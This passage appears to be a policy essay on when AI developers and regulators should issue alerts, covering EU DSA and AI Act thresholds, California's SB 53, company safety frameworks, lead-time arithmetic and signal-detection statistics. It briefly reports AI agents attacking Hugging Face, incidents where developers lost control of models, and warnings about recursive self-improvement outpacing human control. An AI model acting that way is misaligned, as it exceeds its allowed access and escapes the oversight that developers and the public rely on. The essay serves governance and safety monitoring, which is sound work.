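ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its search feature averaged 11.2 million monthly EU users in the six months to October 2024 and 41.3 million in the period to March 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*). The average rose to 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and 159.1 million in the period to March 2026 (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). The European Commission announced the designation on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and the extra duties apply from January 2027.

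OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure in October 2025, so the Commission took ten months to act on a number that was nearly three times the threshold. Another four months will pass before the duties apply. The published figures are six-month averages, so they lag behind actual use when a service is growing quickly. Monthly users had probably passed 45 million by about March 2025, nearly two years before OpenAI has to comply. The user count gave an early signal, but the legal process that followed was slow, partly because ChatGPT didn't fit the law's categories. The Commission eventually called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

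Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million are only the people who use ChatGPT to search the web, and that most people use it differently. Whether the duties extend to ordinary chat is unsettled, though Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. The answer matters because a conversation with a distressed or delusional user may never involve a web search.

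### How to count users

A threshold based on the number of users needs a definition of a user. Röttger and colleagues define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by sending it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send the model requests, but not people who read an AI-written article or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. If those people were included, almost every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model, and the number would be useless for telling models apart.

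The definition works well for chatbots that influence the people who talk to them, but less well for an image tool like Grok, because it would count the people who asked for the pictures and leave out the people shown in them.

The method of counting depends on how people get access to the model:

- **Website or app with accounts:** the number of registered users who send more than N requests to the model within a time T.
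- **Website or app without accounts:** the number of IP addresses (which identify internet connections) that send more than N requests within T. This is slightly less accurate, since one person may use several addresses.
- **Application programming interface (API), through which other software uses the model:** the number of account holders who make more than N requests within T.

Röttger and colleagues suggest one month for T. They don't set N, but they want it above one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users.

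For APIs, "Thresholds for AI Alerts and Incident Reports" favors counting account holders rather than access keys or requests, because one customer can create many keys and send a huge number of requests. But counting account holders can seriously undercount users. If a customer is a company that has built its own app on the model, the API operator may see one account where there are millions of people. The paper proposes that the company behind the app also report how many users it has.

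Suppose a model has 3 million users on its developer's own chatbot and 2,000 API customers, one of which runs a homework app for 5 million students. The developer's figures add up to 3,002,000, and the homework company's report brings the total to 8,002,000. A student who uses both the chatbot and the app is counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to have a negligible effect overall.

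The duty to report would fall on whoever makes the model available, even if someone else built it. This would include a cloud company that hosts another developer's model and an employer that runs one for its staff, but not individuals who run a model at home for their own use.

Public information, such as downloads, "likes" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, or the number of Google searches for a model's name, would be easier to use. Röttger and colleagues reject all of these because they measure popularity and can't show how many people in the EU used a model last month, or when that number fell back below a threshold. Some don't exist for closed models, and others are easy to manipulate. Survey respondents may know that they use ChatGPT, but they seldom know which version of which model is answering them, and the AI Act regulates models. A regulator would also have to survey a large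 sample in every member state about once a month.

The proposal has two thresholds. The first determines which providers must report. Röttger and colleagues think it might plausibly be in the thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of providers. The second determines when a model's total reach becomes relevant to its systemic-risk status, and would probably be in the millions. Each provider above the first threshold would upload a simple spreadsheet every month, and the authority would add up the figures for each model. A provider would have to keep reporting until it could show it had dropped below that threshold.

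No one can set either threshold well yet, because there is almost no public data on how many people use each model. Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing the thresholds. They don't say whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such reports, so the scheme might need new legislation.

### Matching the threshold to its purpose

California's government received similar advice on thresholds shortly before it enacted SB 53. Governor Newsom had asked a group of academics for guidance on AI policy, and they delivered *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June. The report describes four kinds of threshold and advises lawmakers to choose the kind that fits their goal.

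| Based on | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Sparing small companies the cost of compliance | Misses small companies with influential models, and covers large ones that are only trying AI out |
| Cost | Computing used in training | A cheap first filter | Ignores how widely people use the model, and dates quickly |
| The model | Results on tests of hacking ability | Preventing misuse of dangerous abilities | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
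| Impact | Number of commercial users | Closer scrutiny of systems whose wide adoption could cause large-scale harm or disruption | Nobody knows the figure until after release |

Bommasani and colleagues call impact measures promising but see practical problems with them. User numbers are available before slow, cumulative harm occurs, but only after release, which is too late for any rule about how a developer should train or test its model. Outsiders also have trouble checking these numbers, and companies may have reasons to report a low figure. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that may have failed because companies decided for themselves whether it applied to them.

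They add that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount. A model that screens job applicants for a few hundred employers has few direct users but can affect everyone who applies. Annex XIII's criteria wouldn't reflect this effect, since they include the employers as business users but leave out the applicants.

SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, sets thresholds for training compute and developer revenue but none for the number of users. This is consistent with the advice from Bommasani and colleagues, because the law is about catastrophes and they recommend impact thresholds for a different purpose.

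### What a count of users misses

Röttger and colleagues concede that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", and they expect the risks from reach to be less severe than those from the most capable models. For a legislator whose only aim is to prevent mass deaths, this is a nearly decisive argument against a threshold based on the number of users alone.

They reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is disputed, while the harms of wide use are "almost certainly materialising right now". The evidence on chatbots makes this plausible, though most of it shows exposure rather than injury. Wide use also multiplies other dangers, such as a flaw that occasionally gives a user real help with a weapon. Röttger and colleagues leave out a risk that seems more serious than biased answers, namely that hospitals, banks and power companies could all come to depend on the same model and would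 all have problems at once if it failed. The threshold of 10,000 business users in Annex XIII may be a better guide to such dependence than to slow changes in public opinion.

The Grok episode shows a different weakness. X had passed the DSA's threshold of 45 million EU users years earlier and was already subject to the law's strictest rules. The number of users can't have changed much in the last week of December, but their behaviour did, so the threshold did not indicate when the trouble would start.

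Defenders can answer that reach is a reason to keep watching a service, and that an alert is due once harm passes a rate set in advance. Oh needed only a day to measure the problem from outside, so X could have noticed it at least as quickly. But outsiders can't always measure harm. After X restricted what Grok would post on the social network, The New York Times (2026) found that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private, where a researcher like Oh couldn't count them.

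Models that a company uses only internally, like the imaginary System B, are a harder case. Röttger and colleagues would count employees as users, but even 5,000 of them would be far below a threshold in the millions. Defenders of the breadth view can't answer this objection well by counting users, so they have to accept a second threshold for such models, based on something else.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often don't know how many people use them. Reports from hosting companies would help, and Röttger and colleagues argue that private use at home is too small to affect a count in the millions. That argument is reasonable for biased answers, which matter only when many people receive them, but less convincing for abusive images or weapons, where a few private users can do serious damage. A developer who receives an alert also can't recall the copies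 that people have already downloaded.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human supervision, might make user counts misleading. One customer can run 10,000 agents through a single account, and the JRC method would record one user. The people whom the agents email, trade with or attack would be left out of the figures because they would count only as indirectly exposed. EU law partly addresses this, because guidance from the AI Act Service Desk says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating it. A regulator could also count agents or their requests instead of people. Röttger and colleagues had a good reason to reject request counts for chatbots, since one heavy user can send thousands, but a regulator may need to know about those thousands of requests when agents send them.

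## The case for alerting on capabilities before harm occurs

An unreleased model has few users and no victims, so it would not meet a threshold for user count or harm. Supporters of capability alerts want its developer to warn others based on test results. They are concerned first with irreversible harms, such as the spread of an engineered pathogen, where the first incident may also be the worst.

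Early alerts also give governments and developers time to prepare. A government that learns of a new hacking ability needs weeks or months to get hospitals and power companies to fix their software, and the developer needs time to build safeguards. The developer often learns of the ability from its own tests long before release. An alert at that stage allows this work to start before the public can use the system. If an alert led to safeguards that halved the risk from the imaginary System B, which is expected to cause 50 deaths a year, it would prevent 25 of those deaths each year.

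Governments have begun to receive warnings about AI capabilities before harm occurs. On 29 November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), a state body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about an industry-wide trend. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute called itself "highly uncertain". A threshold based on harm would not have required the letter, because it was mainly about what AI systems may soon be able to do.

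### The EU's compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a company may have to notify the Commission about a model before it has finished training it. This duty applies earlier than any other legal duty described so far.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training reaches 10^25 operations, which replaces a direct test of those capabilities. The Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as AI improves. Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text that lets the Commission change the training threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

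Compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Halving the parameters with the same data lowers the total to about 6 × 10^24, which is below it.

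A company can estimate its training compute before it trains anything, and Article 52 relies on this by requiring the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify the Commission then if it exceeds 10^25. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep monitoring the compute it actually uses. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the company.

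The notice contains little information about danger. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the company arrived at the estimate. A provider that contests the classification must also show that its model isn't among the most advanced, for instance with measured or forecast benchmark scores. A provider that accepts the classification can leave test results out of the notice, although it must evaluate the model later under Article 55. At this first stage, the Commission could therefore learn more about a model if its provider contests the classification than if its provider accepts it.

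The provider bears the burden of proof in such a dispute, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone must keep assessing. This is consistent with capability alerts, which concern what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

It is disputed how far the Act applies to models still inside a company's laboratory. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told the outlet's sources that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. That is hard to reconcile with guidelines that expect a notice before training ends.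 Perhaps the early notice is required only for models the company intends to sell in the EU, in which case a model meant purely for internal use could go unreported.

### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The Act's other route doesn't rely on the developer to come forward. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect either of two things:

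- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level;
- a general-purpose model meets the conditions for systemic-risk status in Article 51.

Neither ground requires a minimum number of users, and the second doesn't require a specific danger. The panel can use the second ground to flag a model that ought to be under the stricter rules, such as one whose developer underestimated its compute. In every alert, the panel must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give its reasons.

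The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, to vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model itself or request measures from the provider. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so a request for more evidence restarts the wait.

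Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* contains the Act's introductory statement that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 is weaker because it states only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

The panel also has limited ways to get information. Its members must be independent of AI providers, so none of them sees a company's test results by working there. To get documents from a provider, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. An expert who hears a worrying rumour about an unreleased model might struggle to turn it into a "duly reasoned" alert that 31 people will sign.

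Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on qualified alerts to monitor models between August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began, and August 2026, when it gained full enforcement powers. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission appointed the panel that sends these alerts on 1 June 2026, so nobody could send one for the first ten of those twelve months.

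No qualified alert has become public since then. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but it doesn't need an alert to do that. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's late November notice, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which doesn't mention an alert. The panel could still have issued one, because the regulation doesn't list alerts among the things the panel must publish.

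So far the panel has advised on incidents that had already happened, although it has also begun to plan work on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. It may yet begin to warn of dangers before they cause harm. It had existed for less than six months and had met in person once.

### California's reports on internal use

SB 53 covers some of what the EU may leave out. A large developer must assess the catastrophic risk from using its models internally and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it submits to the office in writing. Unlike most of the law's incident clauses, this duty applies whether or not anyone has been hurt. It suits a company that lets only its own engineers use its most capable model.

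The section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces requires the office to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and exempts them from public-records requests. One reason for this secrecy is that a document explaining how a model might help build a weapon would also interest people who want to build one.

The section requires the office to review developers' incident reports and expressly lets it pass them on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it contains neither provision for the summaries. It also sets no level of risk at which the office or the developer has to do anything further. The summaries give the state a regular source of information if it knows what to look for, but the office could file a worrying one and do nothing about it without breaking any rule in the section.

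### The developers' own levels

The most detailed capability thresholds are in documents that AI companies write for themselves. These include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| Company | Level | What the model can do | Whom the company undertakes to tell |
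|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Make existing routes to severe harm easier, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks | Its internal safety advisory group and its leadership; the public, when it releases the model |
| OpenAI | Critical | Open new routes to severe harm, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Same |
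| Anthropic | CB-1 | Give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | The public, through periodic risk reports |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Give significant help with novel chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | Same |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold | Score high enough in early-warning tests that it may reach a critical level before the next tests | Its own staff, who prepare a response |
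| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing is done to prevent it | Governments, if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so its levels concern events far larger than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in SB 53.

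Google DeepMind distinguishes a warning from actual danger more clearly than the other two, deliberately setting its alert threshold below the critical level. According to Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

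Outsiders get much less from these frameworks than the companies do. Google DeepMind says only that it aims to inform governments, and it judges for itself whether a risk is unmitigated. A reader of a risk report or a model's release notes may learn of a dangerous ability only on the day customers get access to it.

These promises have some legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California can seek a civil penalty if they don't. But each developer writes its own framework and can amend it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. California could therefore penalise a developer for ignoring its own threshold, though it couldn't easily object to a threshold set too high.

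### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far of a public capability alert. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It designated Astra Critical on 1 September, in the post *Path to Astra*, and began a restricted rollout to selected organisations on 3 September.

The alert came before Astra had any outside customers and 25 days before OpenAI settled the question. The three states' definitions of a reportable incident did not require a notice at that point, since a test result injures nobody. A threshold based on users would not have required one either. However, the warning came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so it is weaker evidence that a company will issue a warning when nothing has gone wrong.

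"Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard because it requires a company to issue an alert whenever it can't exclude a danger. Poor tests then lead to more alerts, which gives the company a reason to test better. If a company has to alert only when tests prove a danger, it can avoid alerting by testing badly.

The sequence also shows how little time a voluntary alert may give everyone else. Customers began to get access 27 days after the first announcement, and a bank or hospital that started reviewing its defences on 7 August may not have finished by then. The restrictions on access gave defenders some extra time, but OpenAI decided how much.

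### How early an alert has to come

If capability grows steadily, simple arithmetic gives the level at which an alert is due. Suppose a developer tests its models every two months, and governments and companies need two months to respond to an alert. In the worst case a model passes the alert level just after a test. Two months go by before the next test reveals it and two more before the response is ready, which makes a lead time of four months. The alert level has to be low enough that capability takes at least four months to grow from there to the dangerous level:

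**alert level = dangerous level × 2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time)**

To give four months' warning, the alert should be set at half the dangerous level if capability doubles every four months, and at about 71% of that level if it doubles every eight months.

One common measure of a model's capability is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous once it can independently carry out a cyberattack that would take a skilled person 40 hours.

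| Capability doubles every | Alert level | Alert if 40 hours is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 71% | 28 hours |
| 5 months | 57% | 23 hours |
| 4 months | 50% | 20 hours |
| 3 months | 40% | 16 hours |

The AI Security Institute initially estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026, with newer models in the data, its estimate had fallen to under five months. It has since found even faster improvement in the strongest models.

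A revision like that can make an alert that seemed cautious come too late. Suppose a regulator set the alert at 71% of the dangerous level when the doubling time was eight months. If capability now doubles every four months, a model needs only two months to get from 71% to 100%. In the worst case, the next test falls on the day the model becomes dangerous, leaving no time to respond. A fixed threshold written into law would need regular review or replacement by a formula that includes the latest doubling time.

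More frequent tests help, within limits. With a four-month doubling time, monthly testing cuts the lead time to three months and raises the alert level from 50% to 59%. Continuous testing raises it only to 71%, because the response still takes two months.

Legal delays use up the same margin. With the same four-month doubling time, capability grows by about 8% during the two weeks that the AI Office has to process an alert. California's default schedule is quarterly, so if a developer discovers something the day after it files a summary, the state may not hear of it for three months, during which capability grows by 68%.

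The formula assumes that capability grows smoothly, but new models can bring sudden jumps, and no choice of doubling time can fix this. If one model manages 15-hour tasks and its successor manages 45-hour tasks, the developer passes both the alert level of 20 hours and the danger level of 40 in one step. Testing partly trained versions would catch some of these jumps, which is a good reason to test before training ends.

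### Can tests still work as alarms?

An alert set at a given capability level needs a test that can measure beyond that level, and some of the best-known tests no longer can. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 it said that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Someone who wanted an alert at 20 hours and placed the danger at 40 couldn't rely on those tests to tell whether a model had passed either level.

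Defenders of capability alerts can answer that a developer still learns something when a model outgrows a test. "At least 16 hours" isn't a precise figure, but under a "cannot rule out" standard it would justify an alert if the danger threshold were anywhere near that level. This works for the first such model, but once every new leading model exceeds the scale, each one triggers an alert and the recipients can't tell which alerts matter. The approach therefore depends on somebody paying for harder tests, which are expensive to build if each task would take a skilled person a week.

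Compute doesn't wear out as tests do, but the European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually starts to miss dangerous models. It also catches large models that aren't especially capable. Still, no other measure is available before training, and mistakes can be corrected, since the provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model. Compute seems adequate for deciding which developers have to run tests, but poor for deciding when to issue a warning.

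Critics worry most that AI companies test their own models. The company chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, and sets the level that counts as dangerous. It also loses money if the result delays a release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

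The EU has some of the means to do so. The AI Office can demand documents from a provider, with fines for false or incomplete answers, and can evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. But the office has few staff for this work. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, and they have to follow several companies that each release new models every few months.

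Supporters of harm thresholds add that a model might pass every test of hacking skill and never hurt anyone, because its safeguards hold or because criminals prefer simpler tools. This is true, so a capability alert should have milder consequences than a report of a death. Asking a developer to share its results with a government, or to limit access for two months, burdens it far less than banning the model would. The objection is stronger against rules that attach heavy penalties to a test score.

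Tests may give no advance warning of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems would build their successors without people. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and the AI Security Institute's letter also discussed this danger. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico, the institute warned that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun. If so, the two months between tests would be the most dangerous part of the schedule, and a developer would have to track each week how much of its own research its models were doing.

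## How a threshold trades false alarms against late warnings

Any alert threshold will lead to some mistakes. If officials send alerts on weak evidence, many will concern systems that would not have hurt anyone. If they wait for strong evidence, some warnings will come late or never. Much of the dispute over severity, breadth and capability is about which of these mistakes is worse. Signal detection theory, the statistics of distinguishing real signals from noise, offers a way to work out the consequences of each choice, but it doesn't settle that dispute.

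### Hits, misses and false alarms

An official might score every worrying sign about AI systems by how strongly it points to danger, and send an alert whenever the score is above a chosen cut-off. Signs of real danger tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because some dangerous models attract little attention and some harmless models do alarming things in tests. An alert about a real danger is a hit, and an alert about a harmless system is a false alarm. A real danger that scores below the cut-off is a miss, and a harmless sign that scores below it is a correct rejection.

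Raising the cut-off removes some false alarms but turns some hits into misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better evidence can reduce both errors, by making the scores of real and harmless signs overlap less. Statisticians measure how far apart the two sets of scores are with d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between their averages in standard deviations.

Tornado warnings in the United States illustrate this trade-off. Brooks and Correia analysed 31 years of them in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*. In 2011, 70% of tornadoes had a warning in place before they touched down. After that spring's deadly tornadoes there were calls for fewer false alarms, and from 2012 forecasters seem to have required more evidence before issuing a warning. False alarms fell, but only about half of tornadoes from 2013 to 2016 had an advance warning, and the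 average notice for 2012 to 2016 was 15.6 minutes, down from 18.8 in earlier decades. Brooks and Correia found no sign that the forecasts had got better or worse. They attributed the change mostly to a stricter threshold, along with a shorter standard length for warnings.

Most of the lost warnings were for weak tornadoes, which probably limited the harm to people. A regulator can't assume the same for AI, because nobody knows whether the most dangerous models also show the clearest warning signs.

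### When the probability of danger justifies an alert

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the danger isn't real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. The alert is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

**alert when p > F ÷ (F + M)**

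If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for an alert is a 10% probability of harm, and if a miss is 999 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1%. Severe harms therefore justify alerts on much weaker evidence than mild ones do.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this reasoning to Aesop's fable. In its example, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. A response costs $60 and an attack $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of an attack is above 10%. He would then be acting in the village's interest even if up to nine in ten of his alarms were false.

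M should include only the harm that an alert could still prevent. If a warning about an engineered pathogen would save a tenth of the victims, M is a tenth of the total harm, and the cut-off rises accordingly.

A law that requires a report only after harm is confirmed in effect sets the threshold close to a 100% probability of harm. If the report is meant to warn people about that same harm, a 99% threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a missed warning. That is hard to believe when the harm is an attack that kills 50 people.

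At the other extreme, where M is the death of everyone on Earth, the formula sets the cut-off so low that almost any suspicion exceeds it, and the alerts no longer help anyone decide what to worry about. People also can't reliably distinguish a probability of one in 100,000 from one in a million.

### A worked example

Suppose a national AI office receives 10,000 signals a year, and 10 of them point to real dangers (all figures are invented). The office can apply a loose rule or a strict one.

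| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 9 | 6 |
| Real dangers missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | About 500 | About 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 11% |

Even under the strict rule, nearly nine in ten alerts are false because real dangers are so rare. Both rules imply a d′ between 2.8 and 2.9, so the office's evidence is about equally good under both, and only the cut-off has changed.

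The loose rule catches three more dangers than the strict rule and raises 450 more false alarms. It is the better rule if 3 × M is greater than 450 × F, meaning that a miss is more than about 150 times as harmful as a false alarm. The formula F ÷ (F + M) gives the same answer. Of the 453 signals the two rules treat differently, three are real, or one in 151, and the formula equals 1/151 when M is 150 times F. If a miss is less than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm, even the strict rule does more harm than good.

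The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on what happens after the alert. If an official spends a day questioning the developer, at a cost of $1,000, the loose rule is better when a miss costs more than $150,000. If the developer has to withdraw a product for a week and loses $10 million, the loose rule is better only when a miss costs more than $1.5 billion. People who want early alerts therefore have a good reason to keep the first response cheap.

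### What a large number of users changes

Breadth of deployment affects the number of false alarms, even though it isn't in the formula. If a monitoring program wrongly flags one conversation in a million, it produces one false alarm a day on a service with a million daily conversations and 100 on a service with 100 million. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that people have to check these alerts, and that it may get harder to balance sensitivity against workload as AI systems grow. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company can apparently have many automatic alerts and still miss much of what goes wrong.

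Wide use also has an advantage, because it makes small changes in the rate of harm visible. If harmful events are independent of one another, an increase stands clear of random variation (by three standard deviations) once enough events would have occurred at the old rate:

**events needed ≈ (3 ÷ proportional increase)²**

It takes about 225 events to detect a 20% increase in their rate. Suppose that one user in a million suffers an injury each week. A chatbot with 500 million users would have 500 injuries a week, so the increase could be detected within four days. With a million users, detection would take more than four years. Detecting a 5% increase would take about seven weeks even with 500 million users. These estimates assume that somebody records the injuries and knows the old rate, which is often not the case for AI.

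The developer of a popular chatbot can therefore watch the overall rate of harm and send an alert when it passes a tolerance set in advance. The developer of the imaginary System B, which has only 200 testers, can't do this.

### Testing reports as they arrive

Checking a rate repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a regulator checks a harmless system every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the regulator checks.

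In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) designed such tests for reports from the public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) explains that individuals can reveal harms nobody thought to look for, but that someone has to combine their reports before anyone can act on them.

To find groups of people whom a system harms unusually often, the tests compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. If young men are 10% of users but send 30% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of three. Whoever runs the database chooses the factor, β, above which the test should raise an alarm.

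In one version, the statistician starts with an imaginary dollar for each group and bets, report after report, that the group is overrepresented by more than β. If it isn't, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, raising an alarm when any group's total reaches $290 keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 10%.

Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used the reports from 2021 in the order they arrived, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports. With β at 3, it flagged them on 5 April, after 80 reports. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May with β at 2, which fits with regulators authorising the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 only that month. Later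 studies confirmed that young men were most affected.

The result is encouraging, but Dai and colleagues knew which side effect to look for, whereas in 2021 doctors first had to raise the suspicion in case studies.

Their other trial used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders, where earlier research had found racial disparities. It had 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Nobody had sent in reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated them. The table gives the betting test's average results when every rejected applicant sends in a report. The last column compares how often lenders rejected applicants with low debt relative to their income, in the first group flagged and among all applicants.

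| β | Reports before the first alarm | Rejection rate of the flagged group, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 519 | 1.65 times |
| 1.4 | 1,073 | 1.72 times |
| 1.6 | 2,714 | 1.75 times |
| 1.8 | 9,977 | 1.89 times |

Raising the threshold β by half made the wait for an alarm 19 times as long, but the groups it identified were only slightly worse off than those found with the lower β. In one setting, another test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 attempts. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which is statistically valid.

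The tests can't be used to distinguish a group that suffers more harm from one that complains more. If no group reports its harms at more than 1.25 times the average rate, a group overrepresented by a factor of 1.75 must suffer at least 1.4 times the average harm (1.75 ÷ 1.25). Without some such assumption, an alarm isn't evidence that the group suffers more harm. The tests also detect large groups sooner than small ones that are equally badly affected.

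A more serious limitation for AI is that the tests compare groups with one another. If an update makes a chatbot worse for everybody equally, no group becomes overrepresented and the tests raise no alarm. To detect that, a regulator needs to know how much people use the system to calculate a rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also calls for better data on exposure and on when incidents happened. It suggests stricter reporting duties once a type of harm passes preset thresholds, for example when it changes from rare to rapidly spreading.

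### The cost of delay

A late warning can look like a success in the statistics. Before October 2007, the US weather service counted a tornado as detected even if the warning came after the tornado touched down. Brooks and Correia point out that a service could have scored 100% by this measure without ever warning anyone in advance. California would make the same mistake if it judged SB 53 by the share of incidents that developers report, since most of the reports the law requires come after someone is hurt.

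Delay matters most when officials must decide whether to investigate before alerting anyone. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the same choice in medicine. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower cut-off, orders a test if it is between the two, and treats the patient without testing if it is above the upper one.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a false alarm carries a loss of 100, a miss a loss of 900, and an inquiry that always gives the right answer a loss of 9. Without an inquiry, the regulator should alert once the probability that the danger is real reaches 10%. If the inquiry takes no time, it is the best choice between 1% and 91%. But if half of the preventable harm would happen during the inquiry, that range shrinks to 2% to about 17%. Above that, the regulator should send the alert first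 and investigate afterward.

Earlier warnings help only up to a point. Brooks and Correia cite research that found tornado deaths fall as warning times increase to about 15 minutes, with little or no further benefit after that. For AI, the equivalent limit is the time governments and companies need to respond.

### Alert fatigue

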